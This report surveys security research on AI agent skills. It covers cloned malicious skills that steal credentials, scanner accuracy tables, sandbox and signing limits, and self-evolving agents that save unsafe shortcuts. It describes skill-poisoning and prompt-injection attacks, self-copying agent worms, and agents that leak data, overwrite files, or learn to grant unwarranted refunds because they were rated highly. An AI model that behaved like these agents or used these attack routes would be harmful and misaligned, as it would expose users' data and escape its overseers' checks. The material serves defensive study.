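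In August, another security company, Zenity Labs, reported that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026). The number of victims may be much smaller, because some people may have downloaded the skills before they became harmful, automated systems can install the same skill many times, and Li, Wu and colleagues list faked popularity among the campaign's methods. The hosting sites removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about them, but copies remained in other repositories and on users' computers because the format has no way to recall an installed skill.

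### How well do scanners work?

Scanners check a skill before a registry lists it or before a user installs it. Some search for known patterns, and others have a language model read the text and code together. Guo, Jia and colleagues tested nine scanners in twelve configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks. The researchers had a language model write others and kept the 3,214 that caused the intended harm in a sandbox. The remaining 27 came from the scanners' own test files.

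The last column below shows what the results would mean for a registry where 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in the January count. If *p* is the share of malicious skills, *r* the share of them that a scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, then

```
share of alarms that are correct = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)
```

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of alarms that would be correct |
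| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry, patterns and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, patterns and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, language model | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Cisco, patterns only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| Snyk, patterns only | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal, many antivirus programs | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

In a registry of 100,000 skills, Sentry's scanner would catch 157 of the 160 malicious ones but also flag about 23,400 harmless ones. A person or a second program would have to check every flagged skill. VirusTotal would raise only about 100 false alarms but miss 125 malicious skills. These figures are approximate because false alarms may be more or less common for ordinary skills than for the popular ones tested.

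The scanners' ranking also depends on the kind of attack. On the 703 skills from real attacks, VirusTotal caught 87.9% and AI-Infra-Guard 74.0%. Most of those skills tricked the user or agent into installing malware, and 81% came from two accounts. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. A registry that chose its scanner based on past attacks could therefore miss a different kind of attack.

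Most scanners catch a smaller share of attacks through written instructions than of attacks through code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of code attacks but 74.8% of instruction attacks, and Cisco's pattern scanner caught 46.9% and 18.7%. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of instruction attacks according to the results in *MalSkillBench*, although the paper's abstract says the strongest scanner collapses on them.

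Chen, Ji and colleagues tested the limits of pattern matching on 266 malicious skills they made themselves. Their scanner caught 62% overall and 93% of those that stole data. Data theft tends to leave a recognisable trail from a password file to the network. The scanner caught only 5 of the 12 that used prompt injection and none of the 11 that destroyed files. The command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder contains temporary files or the user's work. The last two rates are rough because there were so few examples.

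If a scanner misses an attack, the agent may still notice it. Chen, Ji and colleagues let two models use malicious skills in a sandbox containing a fake credential. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the credential in 1 of 150 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 12 of 236. The two models received partly different sets of skills, so the comparison is only suggestive. Claude rarely refused outright, and more often pointed out the danger but still carried out part of the task.

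### What the other defenses miss

A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a skill can reach, so it can limit the damage from a harmful script, even one that no scanner recognised. But a skill needs some access to do its job. If a meter-reading skill has to open the company's meter files and contact the supplier's website, a sandbox that allows both may not stop it from sending the files to the wrong place. Protection also varies between products. Li, Wu and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox through Claude's programming interface but with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation.

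Limited permissions work only if the harness enforces them. The specification doesn't require a harness to treat a skill's optional list of tools as a limit. Claude Code uses the list to decide whether to allow a tool, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. Permissions also can't prevent misuse of a tool the skill needs. The email skill that copied messages to an outsider needed only permission to send email.

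Fixing a skill's version prevents an author or attacker from replacing the skill after someone has reviewed it. The harness can store a hash of the reviewed files and refuse any files that don't match. This wouldn't have stopped AIR's test skill, because its files never changed. It also doesn't control packages that the skill downloads later, unless the author fixes their versions too. The harness must also perform the check correctly. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin (an add-on for the agent) despite a fixed version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the agents requested the reviewed version but never verified that the files they received matched it. Fixing the version also delays repairs until someone approves an update.

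A digital signature lets a user check who published a skill and whether anyone has altered it since. Signatures would make it harder to imitate a well-known publisher, as the attackers on ClawHub did. They don't show that the publisher is honest or competent, and an attacker who steals the publisher's signing key can sign a harmful version. Like a hash, a signature doesn't protect outside web pages.

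Human approval offers limited protection because the user typically approves a skill once, before it has done anything, based on its author's description. Reading the files helps, but the maintainers who reviewed AIR's skill had no harmful text to find. Asking for approval before each risky action would give the user more control but cause frequent interruptions. It would work best if the request showed exactly which files the agent would send and to what address, since a general request to "run the report script" would give the user little basis for refusing.

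## What are the risks when agents write and spread skills themselves?

An agent can cause harm with a skill it wrote itself, even when nobody is attacking it. Typically, it saves a method that worked once and later uses it in a situation where it is unsafe. Models from 2025 and early 2026 often did this in tests. A saved skill also remains after the conversation ends, so an agent that passes its safety tests at release can behave differently later, even though its weights haven't changed. Checking skills when an agent saves them and again when it uses them prevents much of this harm, but makes the agent somewhat less useful.

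### How a useful shortcut becomes unsafe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a pair of tasks that illustrates the problem. In the first, a user asks an agent to send the poster and agenda for an event to everyone who registered, using a public link. The agent might save its method as this tool:

```python
def share_file(path, recipients):
    link = create_link(path, access="anyone")
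    send_email(recipients, link)
```

The tool does no harm here, because the poster is meant for the public. In the second task, a user asks the agent to share a draft of the company's internal financial report with the board. The agent finds and calls a tool that sends a file to a list of people. The board members get the report, but anyone else who obtains the link can get it too.

Neither user asked for anything harmful, and the code did the same thing both times, but the saved tool doesn't record why a public link was acceptable the first time. In the formal definition of a skill, *S = (C, π, T, R)*, the procedure *π* is unchanged but the applicability condition *C* is too broad. A safer version would limit access to the named recipients unless the user asked for a public link.

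Shao and colleagues call this kind of drift misevolution, meaning that an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to unintended and harmful behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent running GPT-4.1 wrote a tool that makes one folder identical to another. When a user later asked it to update a single settings file in a live system, the agent chose that tool, which would have deleted all the other settings files.

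An agent can also learn bad behaviour from high ratings. Shao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B handle 100 rounds of simulated customer service, storing its actions and the customers' ratings. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety scores fell sharply.

### What the 2025 experiments found

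The experiment on self-written tools used 25 pairs of tasks, each aimed at a different security flaw. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was similar but risky. In one pair, the agent wrote a tool to check whether a web address belonged to a given domain, but the tool only tested how the address ended, so it accepted `malicious_example.com` as part of `example.com`.

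Across eight models, agents produced an unsafe result in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, with a range of 56% to 76%. The paper's introduction gives the figure as "over 76%", but only GPT-4o, the worst model, reached 76%. The saved tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, so scanning the tools' code would have missed almost half of the unsafe results.

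The flaws arose because agents wrote simple code that completed the first task, and nothing in that task exposed the weakness. The results don't show how much saving the tools contributed, since an agent without a saved tool might write the same flawed code from scratch.

A second experiment tested whether agents would reject harmful tools from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to package each project as a tool. The best model refused 7.3% of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of nearly 93%. The other five refused 0.3% to 4.9% of the time.

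The researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to trust code by default. Their prompt probably contributed, because it told the models to rely mainly on the project's README file and use the code only for reference. When they added an instruction to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe projects, the best model's refusal rate rose to 69.0%, so it could recognise many of the threats when told to check for them.

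Shao and colleagues also studied changes to an agent's weights, its memory and its workflow (the way it arranges the steps of a task). The table shows how often the agents behaved safely, with and without the remedy that the researchers tried:

| What the agent changed or added | Before | After | After, with remedy | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, by training on coding problems it set itself | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% | Extra safety training |
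| Memory, with lessons from coding tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | A note to treat memories as references, not rules |
| Memory, with past actions and their ratings | 100% | 28.2% | 48.6% | The same note |
| Tools it wrote itself | – | 34.5% | Not tested | A scan before saving and a check before reuse |
| Tools from outside (best model) | – | 7.3% | 69.0% | An instruction to assess safety |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | An instruction to avoid unsafe answers |

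None of the remedies fully restored the original level of safety. The third row comes from 40 cases with histories the researchers wrote by hand, mostly to test whether the agent would take a harmful shortcut that had good past ratings. These cases show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in practice.

An agent can become less safe even as its score on useful work rises. After the coding agent in the second row stored its lessons, it refused far fewer harmful requests, while its success rate on 50 programming tasks rose from 46% to 60%.

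### Do newer models avoid these mistakes?

A team that included several of the same researchers repeated the memory and tool tests in February 2026. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 11 newer models, although developers have since replaced many of these too. The table gives the share of unsafe results for five of them. The memory figures are averages over sales, customer service, medicine and finance:

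| Model | Memory: none → with memory → with safety reminder | Self-written tools: without → with reminder | Malicious projects: without → with reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% → 62.5% → 32.5% | 24% → 20% | 83.7% → 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% → 0% | 40% → 40% | 86.2% → 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% → 77.5% → 37.5% | 56% → 16% | 95.0% → 2.7% |
| Grok 4 | 12.5% → 75.0% → 57.5% | 48% → 32% | 94.4% → 70.0% |
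| Kimi K2 | 15.0% → 65.0% → 65.0% | 40% → 52% | 88.2% → 86.8% |

All 11 models reused unsafe tools, at rates of 24% to 56%, somewhat lower than in 2025. The memory problem didn't affect Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made no unsafe decisions with or without stored experience.

The reminders worked very well for some models against malicious code from outside, but they helped much less with self-written tools. For nine of the ten models tested with a reminder, it changed the outcome in at most four of the 25 cases. One possible reason is that self-written tools are often unsafe because they lack a safeguard, such as a limit on who can open a link, and a missing safeguard is harder to notice than malicious code.

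Agents that change themselves can become more resistant to attacks. Liu and colleagues also let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own standing instructions. They then gave four models the instructions that one agent had rewritten and tried 30 prompt injection attacks. The attacks' success rate fell for all four models, by 3.3 to 20.0 percentage points. Many popular posts on the site discussed security, so the agents may have learned caution from what they read.

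### How a bad skill persists and spreads

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced how an unsafe skill saved during one task can cause harm in later ones. The researchers ran 25 series of 21 tasks each. The first 18 tasks in a series alternated between blocks of malicious tasks and blocks of related harmless ones, and the agent could update its skills after each block. The last three were harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers kept only the skill library from one task to the next.

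In the main example, a user asks for a script that sends a file of private settings to an outside address whenever the code changes, and asks the agent to save this as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup. The agent follows the saved skill and creates the same leak, although it would have handled the request safely without the skill.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of an agent harness and a method for learning skills, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7:

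| Stage | Combinations |
| --- | --- |
| Saved an unsafe skill | 21 of 21 |
| Retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 of 21 |
| Caused harm in the new session | 15 of 21 |

These skills came from malicious requests, so the experiment doesn't show that agents go wrong by themselves. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average share of new-session tasks that ended in harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In a separate test, also without malicious tasks, the average was 16.0% for Claude Code with one learning method and Hermes Agent with its built-in one. If the conditions were comparable, these two combinations may account for nearly all of the 1.5% (2 × 16.0% / 21). Shao and colleagues found much higher rates without malicious users, but they had designed the second task in each pair to expose a flaw.

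Hermes is also poor at keeping harmful content out of what it saves. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 40 pieces of harmful content for Hermes to learn from. All 40 persisted, and Hermes's security scanner blocked only one attempt.

Sharing a flawed tool multiplies the damage it does. Suppose one agent in a company shares five files a week using the public-link tool, and one file in 50 is private. In four weeks it shares 20 files, so the expected number of leaks is 0.4. If 40 agents use the tool, the expected number is 16. Wider use also produces evidence of the flaw sooner. If someone notices the first leak and fixes the tool, sharing the tool mostly makes that leak happen earlier. But a leak may go unnoticed, and then the number of leaks grows with the number of agents.

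Stored text can spread without anyone choosing to share it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) showed in controlled tests that planted instructions can copy themselves from one agent to another through the files that agents save and later reread.

### Why a safety test at release is not enough

If *π* now stands for the agent's basic behaviour and *L* for its skill library, Mao and colleagues write what it does on task *q* as

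```
π_L(q)
```

A test at release covers only the skill library the agent has that day. Months later the agent has a different library and may act differently on the same task, even though its model's weights haven't changed. Two customers who start with the same agent can also end up with very different libraries, so testing one customer's agent doesn't cover the other's.

Even harmless skills can change the result of a safety test. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models harmless skills and then made harmful requests. In one example, a model in a simulated kitchen refused to put a phone in a microwave, but when given a general skill for household tasks, it put the phone in and turned the microwave on. Across three benchmarks, the skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks and the share of harmful requests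 that led to an unsafe action by 10.3 percentage points each.

The content of the skills mattered. Relevant skills led to unsafe actions in 53.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for randomly chosen skills and 39.1% for unrelated text of the same length. A hundred rounds of improvement based only on harmless tasks raised the unsafe share by another 4.9 points. The models tested were mostly small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may respond differently.

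Safety tests therefore need to cover the skill library as well as the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, recommends testing agents repeatedly as they change. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) also calls for tests of how skills enter a library, how they combine and where they came from.

A company could copy its agent's current skill library into a sandbox and run the same safety tests on the agent with and without the library. Deciding when to test is harder. The customer service agent would have passed at round 50 and failed at round 60, but a full test after every saved skill would be slow and expensive. A short test at each save and a full one at regular intervals would be a reasonable compromise.

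### Are files safer than training?

One reply to these concerns is that changes to skill files are at least easier to inspect and undo than changes made by training. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes a library that keeps every version of a skill and a record of its origin, so a reviewer can trace how it changed. Lin and colleagues add that a developer can precisely reverse an edit to text but not a change to a model's weights.

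Shao and colleagues' training experiment supports this reply. One coding model's refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6% after it trained on problems it had set itself. The researchers inspected the training data for this method and found only ordinary coding tasks, so reading the data would not have warned anyone.

But a readable file helps only if the reader can see the problem, and nothing in `share_file` looks suspicious to someone thinking about posters. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer. The average ratings for the different combinations ranged from 3.0 to 4.2.

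The reader also has to know where to look. Liu and colleagues found that agents in the OpenClaw harness stored what they had learned in six forms, including logs, changes to Python code and edits to skill files. Even after deleting the file-sharing tool, someone would still have to find and close every public link it had created.

### Controls on saving, using and sharing

Most skill libraries don't retest a stored procedure before an agent uses it, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026). Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve, a system that adds safety checks. When an agent saves a skill, one model looks for unsafe steps and another deletes or narrows them, without adding any text. When the agent later searches its library, the system favours useful, low-risk skills, and it retires skills that have led to harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests whether a repaired skill still works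 on harmless tasks.

The comparison used OpenClaw with two learning methods. It included SecureClaw, a set of security rules for OpenClaw, and a version of SafeEvolve that considered only usefulness:

| Control | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
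| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve was by far the best at keeping unsafe skills out of use, but it also reduced how much useful work agents completed. Actual harm occurred in one fewer task out of 150 with SafeEvolve than with SecureClaw. Removing unsafe skills is still useful, because a skill that does no harm in three test tasks may do harm later.

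Testing a skill before saving it can catch flaws that appear whenever the tool is used, such as the faulty domain check. It will miss the file-sharing problem unless the tester tries a private file. Tests therefore need to include cases where the skill should not apply, and the agent that wrote the skill may be the least likely to think of them.

A check just before the agent acts can use more information, because the file and its recipients are known by then. Zhang and colleagues tested such a check on every proposed tool call. It reduced the share of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points on the three benchmarks, and the agents kept some of the benefit of their skills on harmless tasks.

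With separate approval, which is optional in Hermes, a person or a model other than the author decides whether to keep a skill. Reviewing only the skill would probably not have stopped the leak, because the tool looks reasonable on its own. A request to approve a public link to the financial report would have looked wrong immediately.

Records of origin show which task a skill came from and what happened when agents used it. If the record shows that `share_file` was written for a public poster, an agent has reason to check it before using it on a financial report. In Mao and colleagues' tests, harm on harmless tasks during learning rose from 4.4% to 8.2% when SafeEvolve stopped linking bad outcomes to the skills behind them. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a library that logs the statistics behind each decision to keep or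 remove a skill. The paper acknowledges that a harmful skill stays in use until enough evidence accumulates, which is too slow if a single use can leak a confidential file.

Hermes archives some skills that have gone unused for a set period, but that rule would never remove an unsafe shortcut that an agent uses every day. An expiry date that forces a new test would also apply to that shortcut. Retiring skills based on evidence made SafeEvolve retrieve unsafe skills half as often (8.7% instead of 17.3%), but the agents also completed fewer of the new tasks (40.7% instead of 60.7%).

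Rollback, which restores an earlier version of a library, is simple for one agent but harder once others have copied a skill, rewritten it or built new skills on it. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well anyone can repair these copies and derived skills, or on whether the problem returns when the agents resume learning. A repair has to reach every copy that could become active again, even though an attacker needs only one route that works.

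So it is worth limiting how widely a skill can spread before anyone has tested it. SkillClaw's nightly test compares only how well skills do the day's tasks, so the public-link tool could easily pass. A company could instead keep each new skill with the agent that wrote it until the skill has passed safety tests on the kinds of files other users have, and let only a separate reviewer add it to the shared library. Zha and Wang propose stricter limits for text from untrusted sources. Their system keeps such text out of trusted memory and restricts what an agent can do after reading it. It blocked all the self-copying attacks they had demonstrated.
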